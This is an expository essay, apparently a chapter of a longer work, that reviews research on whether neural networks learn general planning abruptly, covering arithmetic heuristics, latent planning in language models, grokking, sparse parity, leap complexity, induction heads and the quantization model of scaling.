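Networks don't always learn a compact general method even when one exists. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) argues that language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics". It matches individual neurons to rules about the result, such as a pattern in its digits or the range it falls in. One neuron raises the scores of answers that include 5, 05, 005 and 905. A rule like this can't add two numbers by itself, but a combination of rules can. If one rule favours results that end in 5 and another favours results between 900 and 909, 905 will score highest.

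This process isn't search, because no part of it takes a goal and returns a plan, so there is nothing to retarget. It also counts against a simple version of the compression argument, because the network didn't learn the addition method taught in school, which is short and works for numbers of any length. That method handles columns one at a time, carrying digits, which uses up layers, while a network can apply many rough rules at once. We would expect this kind of tradeoff under Vendrov's fixed budget.

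Vafa and colleagues (2025) reported something similar in physics, where models learned to predict orbits without learning Newtonian mechanics. Their result concerns the world model a planner would need, not planning itself. A planner has to predict the effects of actions it has never seen, and rules that reproduce familiar orbits may not help it predict where a spacecraft will go if it fires its engine. A network that learned to search but had only rules like these for predicting outcomes would still plan badly in unfamiliar situations.

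### Planning inside language models

If a probe can predict a language model's later words, that is only weak evidence that the model planned them, because a program that writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on is entirely predictable without planning anything. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, therefore set two conditions for planning. The model must have an internal representation of a word that causes it to write that word later, which they call forward planning. The same representation must also cause the model to write earlier words that lead up to that word, which they call backward planning.

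They give the example of a model completing a sentence about the capital of Texas. The model may represent "Austin" as soon as it reads "Texas", and this may cause it to write "Austin" two words later. But the model would write "is" before the answer whatever the capital was, so "is" is not part of a plan. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) similarly distinguishes between detecting information about future text with a probe and finding places in the network where changing that information changes the text.

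*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known case that meets both conditions, in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". According to Hanna and Ameisen, the model represented "rabbit" in advance, and this representation shaped the whole line, including its last word. When the researchers changed the planned word, the model wrote a different ending and different words leading up to it.

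This is a small example of search in the wide sense, since the model has a goal (the final word) and produces a series of words that reaches it. It is also the clearest example of retargeting in any of these studies, because the model could pursue a new goal when researchers inserted one. But the goals were all words that could end a line of verse, whereas Benito's planning could serve goals as different as finding housing and shipping books.

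Smaller models plan less. Hanna and Ameisen tested five models from the openly available Qwen-3 family, ranging from 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters. One task was to continue "Someone who handles financial records is", where a model has to select "accountant" before it can correctly choose "an" as the next word. Models with up to 1.7 billion parameters always wrote "a". Performance improved smoothly through the middle sizes, and the largest model wrote "an" in over 80 per cent of the cases that called for it.

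The larger models represented the noun before they wrote the article. Suppressing this representation made correct uses of "an" less likely, while making it five times as strong greatly improved performance on the cases the models had got wrong. Even the models with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters, which often failed the task, had the beginnings of this mechanism, so it seems to strengthen with size rather than appear fully formed in the largest model.

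The Qwen models did worse when planning had to cover a whole line. Hanna and Ameisen gave them the first lines of 985 rhyming couplets, and the largest model produced a rhyme about 60 per cent of the time, mostly by a shortcut. Near the end of the second line, it attended to the end of the first and used that sound to find a matching word. When the researchers replaced the sound with a different one, the larger models produced the new rhyme about 40 per cent of the time. But the words before the rhyme suited the new sound no better than those the models wrote without the replacement. The models therefore showed forward planning but little sign of backward planning, though in a few cases the largest model seemed to plan a short phrase, such as "in the night".

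Hanna and Ameisen conclude that the models use different circuits for different planning tasks and have no unified mechanism. That is closer to Shah's expectations than to Wentworth's. The evidence is limited, because the largest model they examined had only 14 billion parameters and the Claude result suggests that more capable models plan further ahead. Still, Leela and the language models support only a weak version of the first assumption. Training can produce look-ahead and comparison between plans where the task rewards them, but none of these networks has been shown to have a single process that accepts a wide class of goals.

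The way developers train language models may explain part of this. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that planning is hard to learn, so a model may learn it only after exhausting simpler ways to lower its loss. Ordinary training on text also penalizes poor planning only lightly. If a model wrongly predicts "a" before "accountant", it still receives the correct "an" before predicting the next word, so the mistake affects only one prediction. In reinforcement learning on a model's own output, which developers now use to train models to reason, the model has to continue from its own "a". It must then choose a worse noun or write an ungrammatical sentence, and the whole answer can receive a lower score. This should push a model more strongly towards planning.

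## What happens inside a network that groks?

The idea that a planner could take over from a memorized policy is modelled on grokking, which OpenAI researchers discovered by accident. According to Communications of the ACM's *Training Neural Networks to Grok*, they had left a small network training for much longer than usual and found that it gave nearly perfect answers to questions it had never seen. Whether grokking supports the claim that an AI system could learn search suddenly depends on what changes inside the network, how quickly, and under what conditions.

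### The original experiment

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers to fill in the gaps in arithmetic tables, like multiplication tables. Their best-known run used division modulo 97, where numbers wrap round to 0 after 96, so 96 + 3 = 2. Dividing x by y means finding the number that gives x when multiplied by y. For example, 1 ÷ 2 is 49, because 2 × 49 = 98, which wraps round to 1. The network received each number as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in its input revealed that 5 comes after 4.

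The network trained on half of the table's 9,312 entries and answered nearly all of that half correctly within 1,000 steps. Its accuracy on the other half stayed barely above chance until about step 100,000 and came close to perfect only near step 1,000,000.

The rise came after a very long delay, but it wasn't especially fast. It happened somewhere in the last 900,000 steps of a million-step run. Researchers usually plot these runs on a logarithmic scale, which gives steps 100,000 to 1,000,000 the same width as steps 100 to 1,000, so the rise looks much steeper than it would on a linear scale. If "sudden" means taking up a small fraction of the training run, the most famous example of grokking may not qualify.

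The delay also depended heavily on the amount of data. In a table of ways to rearrange five objects, the network needed about a quarter of the entries to generalize in a reasonable time. Near that limit, cutting the training data by 1 per cent lengthened the median time to generalize by 40 to 50 per cent. With much more data, accuracy on seen and unseen entries rose roughly together. On some tables, the network never generalized within the time allowed. One was the table for x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, where it failed even when it trained on 95 per cent of the entries.

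### Adding numbers on a circle

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what one such network had learned. They trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113, using 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs. Training ran for 40,000 epochs, or passes through all the training examples. The network soon fitted those examples, but its accuracy on the remaining pairs rose to nearly 100 per cent only after around 10,000 epochs.

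The network adds by rotation. Imagine the numbers from 0 to 112 spaced evenly around a circle. Adding b to a then means starting at a's position and turning through b's angle, and going past the top of the circle takes care of the wrapping. The network represents each number by the sine and cosine of its angle, and combines them using two identities from school trigonometry:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

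sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

Here w = 2πk/113, and the whole number k, called the frequency, determines how many times the numbers go round the circle. The network then gives every possible answer c a score of

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc).

The score reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer, because the remaining angle is then zero or a whole number of turns.

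Addition modulo 7 is small enough to work through by hand. With k = 1, each number is 360/7, or about 51.4, degrees further round than the last. To add 5 and 4, the procedure starts from angles of 257.1 and 205.7 degrees. Their cosines are −0.22 and −0.90, and their sines −0.97 and −0.43. The first identity gives (−0.22 × −0.90) − (−0.97 × −0.43) ≈ −0.22, and the second gives about 0.97. These are the cosine and sine of 102.9 degrees, which is the position of 2. This is correct, because 5 + 4 = 9, which wraps round to 2. The number 2 scores 1, its neighbours 1 and 3 score 0.62, and the others score less than zero.

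A lead of 0.38 is reasonably clear, but with 113 numbers the right answer may have a much smaller lead. At frequency 14, for instance, an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998. The network solves this by adding the scores from five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. At frequency 35, the same wrong answer scores −0.990, so its total over the first two frequencies is about 0.008, compared with 2 for the right answer.

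Nanda and colleagues tested this explanation by removing parts of the network's output. Removing any of the five frequencies made its answers considerably worse, and removing everything except the five lowered the loss by 70 per cent. Networks that started from different random parameters used other frequencies but the same method.

### Gradual change behind a sudden rise

Once they knew the method, Nanda and colleagues used two measures to look for it earlier in training. Restricted loss is the network's loss when it can use only the five frequencies, so it falls as the general method improves. Excluded loss is the network's loss on the training examples when it can use everything except those frequencies, so it rises as the network stops relying on memory for those examples.

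| Phase | Epochs | Training loss | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorization | 0–1,400 | falls | stays high | stays high | falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | stays low | stays high | starts to fall | rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | stays low | drops suddenly | keeps falling | levels off |

During the 8,000 epochs of the second phase, the ordinary scores hardly change, but the network steadily replaces its memorized answers with the general method. Test loss drops only in the third phase, when the network removes the rest of the memorized solution. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), which extends the analysis to other operations, describes the memorized part as noise that hampers the general method until the two become competitive.

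A simple example shows how this produces a jump. Suppose that, on an unseen pair, the general method adds 1 point to the right answer's score, while leftover memorization adds 3 points to a wrong answer's score. Every few hundred epochs, the right answer's score rises by 0.1 and the wrong answer's falls by 0.1. The two scores are tied after ten of these intervals, and the network gives the right answer from then on. If most unseen pairs cross over at about the same time, accuracy jumps even though nothing inside the network has changed abruptly.

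In these networks, a gradual internal change underlies the visible jump, which makes grokking a weaker example of a network suddenly acquiring a new algorithm. Learned search is no less worrying for this, since a planner could develop unnoticed in the same way. Developers also couldn't easily use these measures to watch for one. Nanda and colleagues knew which frequencies to track only because they had already reverse-engineered the finished network, and they had no general way to predict when the jump would come.

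Their work also bears on how gradient descent could build a planner if half a planner is useless. They suggest that a network's random starting parameters contain many weak, partial circuits, and that training strengthens the ones that help even slightly. As one part improves, the others become more useful, so progress speeds up. Researchers call this a "lottery ticket" explanation because some circuits happen to start with an advantage. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) also uses a lottery-ticket mechanism to explain how the frequencies emerge in a simpler network without attention. But a general planner would presumably need many more parts than addition on a circle, and even a weak version may be much less likely to exist at the start.

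### Why the general method wins

A network with perfect training accuracy would seem to have no reason to change. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, argue that the reason is weight decay, a form of regularization that penalizes large parameters. The network minimizes

total loss = prediction loss + (α/2) × (sum of the squared parameters),

where α sets the strength of the penalty. The prediction loss never quite reaches zero, because the network can always lower it by becoming more confident in its right answers. It does so by raising their scores (called logits), which usually takes larger parameters. The two terms therefore pull in opposite directions, and the balance favours whichever circuit produces high scores from small parameters. Varma and colleagues call such a circuit efficient.

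"Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency" argues that grokking needs a memorizing circuit that the network learns quickly and a general circuit that it learns more slowly but that is more efficient. The paper tests this in a simple simulation where each of these properties can be changed. With both circuits as described, test loss fell long after training loss. When the general circuit was less efficient than the memorizing one, test loss never fell. When the network learned both circuits equally fast, test loss fell straight away.

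The general circuit's advantage depends on the number of training examples. A memorizing circuit has to store more with almost every new example, whereas a method for addition already covers them all. Suppose that, to reach a given level of confidence, memorization uses one unit of parameter size for every 100 examples, and the general method always uses 12. The general method then uses less parameter size than memorization once there are more than 1,200 examples. Varma and colleagues call this threshold the critical dataset size. Similarly, A* takes less room than a table of routes once the maze has enough junctions.

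This theory led them to predict that a network could also "ungrok". They trained networks on all the pairs in the modular addition task, then continued training on only a small subset. When the subset was below a certain size, test accuracy fell from perfect to nearly zero, although nothing in the subset contradicted the general method. As the theory predicted, this size didn't depend on the strength of the weight decay. So a network can lose a general skill if further training no longer favors it.

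Near the critical dataset size, both circuits can end up influencing the network's output. In 200 runs with between 1,500 and 2,050 examples, at least six ended with clearly middling test accuracy, such as 83 per cent. Many others stayed at middling accuracy for millions of epochs or paused on several plateaus before generalizing fully. Varma and colleagues suspect that accuracy rises each time the network switches to a more efficient circuit that took longer to learn. If a network could learn several versions of a planner, each more efficient than the last, its planning ability might also develop in several smaller steps.

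Weight decay favours small parameters, which isn't the same as favouring short programs, a distinction Vendrov also drew. The experiments on modular addition therefore don't show that weight decay would favour a planner over a set of heuristics. That depends on whether a planner can produce equally confident answers with smaller parameters, which may be true of only some tasks.

However, the famous run by Power and colleagues grokked without weight decay. Varma and colleagues accept that this makes their explanation incomplete, and suspect that gradient descent itself has a similar but weaker effect.

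### From fixed features to learned ones

*Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* (Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues, 2023) gives another explanation, which doesn't depend on weight decay. It concerns the features a network computes from its input, such as the sine of a number's angle. In "lazy" training, these features stay almost as they were at the random start, and the network fits its training examples by changing the proportions in which it combines the features. In "rich" training, the features themselves change. A network that starts lazily can fit its training examples with features that are of little use for any others, and find better features only much later.

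According to Kumar and colleagues, the delay arises when the network starts in lazy training, its initial features suit the task badly, and there is enough data for the network to generalize eventually but not so much that training and test loss fall together. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) describes the slow part mathematically. The network quickly reaches one of many parameter settings that fit the training data perfectly, then drifts slowly among them towards settings with smaller parameters. Weight decay triggers or speeds up this drift.

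The two explanations are largely compatible, since the efficient circuit for modular addition consists of features that the network had to learn. They differ more in what they imply about the delay. *Position* (2025), which studies simplified networks that can be solved mathematically, treats grokking as the result of a poor starting point. If the initial parameters are small enough relative to the outputs the network has to produce, the network learns useful features from the beginning and there is no delay. *Omnigrok* (Liu, Michaud and Tegmark, 2022) showed that experimenters can induce grokking on images, language and molecules, where it doesn't normally appear, and eliminate it on arithmetic.

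A model can grok even if it has no circuits to learn. Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, found the same delay in linear regression, which fits a weighted sum of its inputs to data. They also induced grokking on arithmetic tasks by adding irrelevant information to the input. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) gives one reason for the delay, using a model simple enough to solve. The model may have learned the useful feature almost perfectly and still fail on new examples, because it also learned accidental patterns in its training data. Similar curves can therefore have different causes, and a late jump in test accuracy doesn't prove that a network has just learned an algorithm.

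### What produces or removes the delay

Researchers can now lengthen, shorten or remove the delay almost at will. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) cites work by Lee and colleagues in which amplifying the slowly changing part of the gradient made networks grok more than 50 times faster. Other conditions also affect the delay.

| Condition | Effect | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the 12,769 addition pairs used for training | 10 or 20 per cent: no generalization within 40,000 epochs. 30 to 50 per cent: grokking, with a longer delay for less data. 60 per cent or more: no delay | Nanda and colleagues |
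| Repetition of examples | Five-digit addition: grokking with 700 repeated examples, but no gap between training and test loss with new examples at every step | Nanda and colleagues |
| Regularization | Less weight decay makes the delay longer. Randomly switching off neurons during training can replace weight decay, but a penalty on the parameters' absolute size did not | Nanda and colleagues |
| Initial parameters | Smaller ones shorten or remove the delay | *Position* |
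| Irrelevant inputs | Adding them can induce grokking | Miller and colleagues |

Grokking happens within a fairly narrow range of dataset sizes, where a network has enough data to find the general solution but little enough that it memorizes the examples first. Training must also continue long after the network stops making mistakes on those examples.

### Does this carry over to language models?

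Pretraining, the long first stage in which a language model learns to predict text, is very different from these experiments. A small network that groks may go through its examples thousands of times, whereas a language model usually goes through its training text about once. When Nanda and colleagues gave small networks new examples at every step, the networks still learned some skills abruptly, but they didn't memorize first and generalize later. These differences are a serious objection to any argument that relies on grokking. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, suggests that grokking could become more relevant as developers run out of new text, since training for longer on the same text might produce it. This is a conjecture, without evidence from existing training runs.

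Sceptics also suspect that regularization is weaker in language-model training, which would lengthen any delay. This is harder to judge, because the same amount of weight decay has different effects in different networks. Nanda and colleagues had to use five times as much weight decay for addition modulo 53 as for addition modulo 113 before the network would grok.

Varma and colleagues point to a difference in the available circuits, which may matter even more. In modular addition, a network has a cluster of memorizing circuits and a cluster of general ones, with nothing in between, so switching from one to the other produces a sharp change. Predicting text involves spelling, grammar, arithmetic and much else, and they expect its many circuits to vary widely in efficiency and in how quickly the model learns them. Some will fill the gap between memorization and a fully general method. Leela's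 mixture of look-ahead and cautious rules and the "bag of heuristics" for arithmetic seem closer to these intermediate circuits than to either extreme. If partly general planners also exist, a large model could improve through a series of them.

Those who expect grokking in large models reply that it may happen to many skills at overlapping times, so the average loss would look smooth. Nanda and colleagues found that a network learning five-digit addition learned each digit of the answer in a rapid burst, but the bursts overlapped and weren't visible in the average loss. The network hadn't memorized its examples first, so this wasn't strictly grokking, but it shows that an average can hide an abrupt change. If the reply is right, researchers who examine one skill at a time should find delays that the overall loss hides.

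Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, looked for such delays in OLMoE, an openly available language model with 7 billion parameters. At ten evenly spaced checkpoints, they measured the model's loss on samples of its training text and its accuracy on test questions about mathematics, code, common sense and a scientific field. They found what they call "local" grokking, in which different groups of training examples reached a low, stable loss at different times. Accuracy on related questions rose later, with longer delays for harder material. They found no single point at which the whole model switched from memorizing to generalizing.

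Li and colleagues grouped the test questions by when the model's answers became consistently correct, which makes these leaps less impressive. If the answers to a group of questions all became consistently correct at step 400,000, accuracy on that group is bound to rise sharply around then, even if accuracy on all the questions together rises smoothly. Ten checkpoints are also too few to tell a leap from a gradual rise. Because the model saw most text only once, its loss on a passage could become low before it had read that passage. Li and colleagues count this as memorization but acknowledge that earlier studies might have called it generalization.

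Each checkpoint also received a little training in following instructions before testing, so its scores partly reflect how well it responded to that training.

The evidence from inside the network is more interesting. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each piece of text through only some of its components. After the loss on a group of examples had settled, the examples' routes through the model kept becoming more alike. This suggests that the model was still reorganizing itself after its loss had stopped improving, much as Nanda's network did during circuit formation. In each subject, the correlation between route similarity and test accuracy was also stronger than 0.9. But each correlation is based on at most ten checkpoints, and any two quantities that change steadily over training will be correlated. The change in the routes was also spread over much of the training run.

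*A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* (Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues, 2026) used a narrower test. The researchers took pairs of sentences that differ in one point of grammar, such as "the keys are here" and "the keys is here", and checked whether the model preferred the correct one. To imitate the usual split between training and test examples, they separated pairs whose critical phrase had appeared in a particular stretch of the training text from pairs whose phrase had not. For five grammatical phenomena, the model generalized to the unseen phrases only after a delay. Its internal representation of what is grammatical also became a better guide to which sentence was correct.

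This is closer to the original idea of grokking, because it compares performance on material the model was and wasn't trained on. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) offers some support for the idea that memorization comes before generalization. In Pythia, another family of openly available models, much of the memorization of particular passages came before scores on a broad grammar test first levelled off, at around step 10,000. But memorization and grammar learning partly overlapped, and there was no long period when the model had finished memorizing but had yet to generalize. The delays in these models are also tied to particular phrases or groups of examples, and none of the three studies tested whether the models could plan.

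## Why are some skills learned abruptly, and why does overall learning still look smooth?

A network can learn a skill abruptly without memorizing anything first, as Nanda and colleagues found when they gave small networks new examples at every training step. One possible reason is the second assumption in the argument for a sudden jump, that part of a skill helps very little on its own. The loss would then barely fall until all the parts work together.

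### A skill that works only as the product of its parts

Suppose a skill has two parts with strengths a and b, and the strength of the whole skill is their product, u = ab. For a planner, a might be the ability to predict what an action will do, and b the ability to recognize a good outcome. If either is zero, the skill is worthless. Let the loss be

L = (1 − ab)²/2,

which is 0.5 when the skill is absent and 0 when it is complete.

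Gradient descent with very small steps changes each part at a rate that depends on the slope of the loss:

a′ = b(1 − ab) and b′ = a(1 − ab).

The prime marks a rate of change over time. If the step size is 0.001, one unit of time is 1,000 steps. Each part improves at a rate proportional to the strength of the other, so two weak parts both improve slowly. The strength of the whole skill changes at the rate

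u′ = a′b + ab′ = (a² + b²)(1 − u).

If the parts are equal, a² and b² both equal u, and this becomes

u′ = 2u(1 − u).

The solution is an S-shaped curve along which ln(u/(1 − u)) rises by 2 per unit of time. If a and b both start at 0.01, u starts at 0.0001 and the logarithm starts at about −9.2. The skill reaches half strength when the logarithm reaches zero, after about 4.6 units of time.

This curve isn't very abrupt. The skill takes 3.5 units to reach 10 per cent and another 2.2 to reach 90 per cent, so the second stage is nearly two-fifths of the total time.

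With four equal parts, the rate for each part contains the product of the other three, so a′ = a³(1 − u), where u is now a⁴. The whole skill then changes at the rate

u′ = 4a³a′ = 4a⁶(1 − u) = 4u^1.5(1 − u).

If every part starts at 0.01, the skill starts at a hundred-millionth of its full strength, and the plateau lasts about 5,000 units. The rise from 10 to 90 per cent then takes about 1.8. The same calculation for other numbers of parts gives these times:

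| Number of parts | Time to reach 10 per cent | Time from 10 to 90 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 2.2 |
| 2 | 3.5 | 2.2 |
| 3 | 98 | 2.0 |
| 4 | 5,000 | 1.8 |
| 6 | 25,000,000 | 1.5 |

Extra parts hardly change the speed of the rise. They make it look abrupt because the wait before it is so much longer.

The parts improve throughout that wait. After 4,950 units, each of the four parts has grown tenfold, from 0.01 to 0.1, but the skill is still at 0.01 per cent of full strength and the loss has fallen only from 0.5 to 0.4999. About 50 units later, the skill is nearly complete. Measuring the parts would have revealed progress before this jump, when the loss had barely changed.

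The length of the plateau depends heavily on how strong the parts are at the start. If all four start at 0.1, the plateau lasts about 49 units instead of 5,000. If the network has already learned three of the parts from other tasks, the fourth goes from 0.01 to half strength in less than one unit.

This makes a capability overhang less likely to last. If a network has everything a planner needs except one simple component, and planning would lower the loss, gradient descent should add that component quickly. The overhang can last only if the missing component itself has several weak parts, or if training doesn't reward planning.

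### Hidden progress on a task with no partial credit

Real networks can behave much like this model. Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, trained networks on sparse parity, a task that gives no credit for a partial solution. In one version, the network receives 50 random bits and must predict whether three of them, always in the same positions, contain an odd or even number of 1s. It isn't given the positions, and there are 19,600 possible sets of three.

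Suppose the network has identified two of the three positions. The third bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and changing it reverses the answer, so the network can do no better than guess until it has identified all three.

With suitable settings, ordinary two-layer networks, transformers and several more unusual designs all learned small versions of the task. For almost all of them, the error stayed flat for a long time and then fell quickly, but in two designs with an unusual kind of artificial neuron, it fell steadily from the start. So whether learning is abrupt depends on the network as well as the task.

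The networks' parameters kept moving in a useful direction throughout the plateau, which suggests that the networks were not finding the right positions by random search. With random search, some runs should have succeeded almost immediately by luck, but none did in a million trials. The time each run took also depended mainly on the network's random starting parameters, rather than on the examples it saw.

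Barak and colleagues traced this movement to a small difference in the slope of the loss, which makes training adjust parameters attached to the relevant bits slightly differently from the others. The difference is far too small to affect the network's accuracy, but it adds up over many examples. If k of the n bits are relevant, their analysis of a simple case suggests that about n^(k−1) examples are enough to detect the difference. Ignoring constants and logarithms, that is 2,500 examples for three relevant bits out of 50, 125,000 for four, and about 2 quadrillion for ten.

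They also proved that when a network multiplies at least three parts together, much like the product model, and the number of bits is large enough, its error stays at or above 49 per cent for nearly all of its training (guessing gives 50 per cent). The network then reaches a perfect score comparatively quickly.

These results partly answer the objection that gradient descent couldn't build a planner if half a planner were useless. A useless partial solution can still affect the slope of the loss, which gradient descent follows. But the results also limit how far the second assumption holds. The more parts a network has to get right at once, the more abruptly it will learn the skill, and the less likely it is to do so before training ends. A planner that needed a dozen new components, none of them useful alone, would probably never form.

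A larger network may not learn much faster. Barak and colleagues found that widening their networks sped up learning at first but made little difference beyond a certain width.

### Tasks with a staircase

Most tasks can be learned more gradually than sparse parity. *SGD learning on neural networks* (Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz, 2023) introduced leap complexity, which measures the largest step a network must take without guidance.

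Their simplest examples use inputs z₁, z₂ and so on, each either +1 or −1. The product z₁z₂z₃z₄ is then a parity task, since its sign depends on whether the number of −1s is odd or even. A network that has to learn only this product must discover four inputs at once, so its leap is 4. Now suppose the network has to learn the sum

z₁ + z₁z₂ + z₁z₂z₃ + z₁z₂z₃z₄.

The network can lower its loss by learning z₁ alone. Once it knows z₁, it needs to find only one more input to learn z₁z₂. Each later term also adds only one input, so the leap is 1, even though the sum contains the same difficult product.

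For a general sum of products, one can put the terms in any order and count how many new inputs each adds. The leap is the largest of these counts, in whichever order makes it smallest. Abbe and colleagues conjecture that if there are d inputs in total, a task with leap k takes about d^(k−1) training steps, or about d steps if k is 1. With 100 inputs, and again ignoring constants and logarithms, this gives very different times for three tasks that all include the product of the same six inputs:

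| What the network has to learn | Leap | Approximate number of steps |
|---|---|---|
| z₁ + z₁z₂ + … + z₁z₂z₃z₄z₅z₆ | 1 | 100 |
| z₁z₂z₃ + z₁z₂z₃z₄z₅z₆ | 3 | 10,000 |
| z₁z₂z₃z₄z₅z₆ alone | 6 | 10,000,000,000 |

Adding one intermediate product makes the task a million times faster to learn. In an experiment with 100 inputs, Abbe and colleagues trained a network on a staircase with high, uneven steps, whose four products contained one, five, nine and fourteen inputs. The error fell in drops separated by plateaus as the network learned each product in turn.

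The general formula remains a conjecture. Abbe and colleagues proved it only for certain tasks and for two-layer networks trained in a modified way, one layer at a time, though their experiments with ordinary training agree with it. The theory also assumes that inputs are random and unrelated to one another, unlike the words in a text. Still, it shows that how abruptly a network learns a skill depends on what else the training rewards, as well as on the skill itself. A network rewarded only for perfect 20-step plans would face a very high step, whereas one also rewarded for plans of one, two and three steps would face a staircase of smaller steps.

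### Abrupt changes in language models

Attention heads are the components of a transformer that move information from one position in a text to another. One kind, the induction head, completes repeated patterns. If a text mentions Ada Lovelace and "Ada" appears again later, the head finds what followed "Ada" the first time and raises the probability of "Lovelace". This takes at least two layers. A head in an earlier layer records, at each word, which word came before it, and a head in a later layer uses these records to find the match. Neither head can complete the pattern alone, so the pair resembles a two-part product.

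*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) reports that induction heads form in a short period early in training, during which language models also become much better at using earlier text to predict later text. The change didn't coincide with any scheduled adjustment to the training, and some small models went through the same change on a different dataset. Afterwards, the models were worse at predicting a word when the word before it had previously been followed by something else, which is the error that induction heads would cause.

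*What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) found a similar change in a small, controlled task. The loss fell suddenly to nearly zero as induction heads formed in the second layer, and accuracy reached 99.99 per cent. Earlier in training, the network had lowered its loss by a cruder method, in which heads in the first layer helped to produce answers directly. By the end, removing those heads' direct contribution lowered accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points.

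Induction heads are the best precedent for the idea that one new mechanism could improve performance in many fields at once, because texts on every subject contain repeated patterns. But completing a pattern is far simpler than planning, and the heads form so early in training that comparing finished models would not reveal the change.

Grammar is another case. In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) trained several copies of BERT, a language model that learns by filling in hidden words. In each run, the loss dropped steeply over a span of 20,000–30,000 steps, at most 3 per cent of the planned million.

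The drop had two stages. First, some attention heads began to focus on grammatically related words, such as an adjective and the noun it describes. Shortly afterward, the model became much better at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. To test whether the heads were necessary, Chen and colleagues trained other copies with a penalty for attending to grammatically related words. These models never acquired the more complex grammatical abilities.

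They did learn something else, though. Their loss dropped earlier, at around step 6,000, which suggests that another useful strategy had been competing with the grammatical one. Applying the penalty for only the first 3,000 steps improved the model, although the advantage faded with longer training. So an abrupt change can reflect competition between strategies as well as the completion of a skill.

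Chen and colleagues dated each change by finding the sharpest bend in a curve. Every curve has a sharpest bend, so this method alone can't show that a change was abrupt. Better evidence is that the sudden changes remained when the researchers used continuous measures instead of right-or-wrong scores.

A more recent experiment tracked several connected skills in one network. For *In-Context Algebra* (2025), Todd, Brinkmann and colleagues trained small transformers on sequences of facts such as "kc = f". The letters stood for elements of a group, a mathematical system such as arithmetic on a clock face or the rotations and reflections of a polygon. The letters' meanings changed from one sequence to the next, so the network had to work out how they combined from the earlier facts in the same sequence. For example, if dc = c, then d leaves every letter unchanged, so dp must be p.

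Most runs took between 30,000 and 75,000 steps to reach 99 per cent accuracy on new problems, and the models learned the skills in the same order each time.

| Skill, in order of arrival | How it arrived |
|---|---|
| Putting "=" and "," in the right places | Sharp drop in the loss |
| Knowing which letters belong to the same group | Sharply, soon afterwards |
| Copying an earlier fact, then using its reverse (ck = f from kc = f) | Another sharp drop |
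| Recognizing the letter that changes nothing, and ruling out impossible answers | Gradually and together |
| Chaining several facts to reach a new one | Last, and only partly |

Todd and colleagues suggest that the gradual skills built on copying and other mechanisms the network had already learned, as we would expect from the staircase theory. But the difference between sudden and gradual isn't always clear. Overall accuracy on the questions that copying couldn't answer stayed low and then rose abruptly, even though the two main skills behind those answers seemed to develop gradually when measured separately.

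Chaining facts is the closest of these skills to planning, since it uses the result of one step in the next. The main network succeeded at it only about 60 per cent of the time when given 50 facts, compared with at least 97 per cent for the other skills. This result comes from a single kind of algebra problem, but it doesn't support the idea that networks must learn to chain steps all at once.

Plateaus also became shorter when the networks had more layers, and when each sequence mixed several groups, even though mixing made the problem harder. Large language models have many layers and varied training text. If the same pattern holds for them, they may spend less time on plateaus than small networks trained on a single task.

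### How small jumps add up to a smooth curve

Even when networks learn many things abruptly, their overall loss usually follows a smooth curve called a power law. On this curve, each doubling of a model's size or data removes about the same fraction of the loss that can still be removed.

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, reconcile the two. They assume that a network's abilities consist of separate pieces of knowledge or skill, called quanta, each of which the network has either learned or not. Some are useful more often than others, and the network learns the most useful ones first. The share of examples that need the kth most useful skill is proportional to

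k^−(α+1),

where α is a positive number. If every skill lowers the loss by the same amount on the examples that need it, then the removable loss left after learning n skills is the combined share of all the skills still to come. This is roughly proportional to n^−α, which is a power law. A larger network has room for more skills, so its loss follows the same kind of curve.

Michaud and colleagues tested this on 500 parity tasks, with α set to 0.4, so that the most common task appeared about 6,000 times as often as the rarest. The loss on each task stayed level and then fell sharply. These drops came at different times, and the average loss over all 500 tasks fell smoothly.

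Whether a sudden gain in one skill is visible in the average loss depends on how much of the loss that skill accounts for. Suppose a training run lasts 100,000 steps and the network learns one skill over 1,000 of them, while the rest of the improvement comes from many small skills that it learns evenly throughout the run.

If the skill accounts for 1 per cent of the removable loss, the other skills account for 99 per cent and lower the loss by 0.99 per cent of the removable total every 1,000 steps. During the burst, the loss falls by 1.99 per cent. That is twice the usual rate, but it lasts for only a hundredth of the run, so random variation could easily hide it. If the skill accounts for 20 per cent, the others lower the loss by only 0.8 per cent every 1,000 steps. During the burst, the loss falls by 20.8 per cent, which is 26 times the usual rate, and the curve shows an obvious sudden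 drop.

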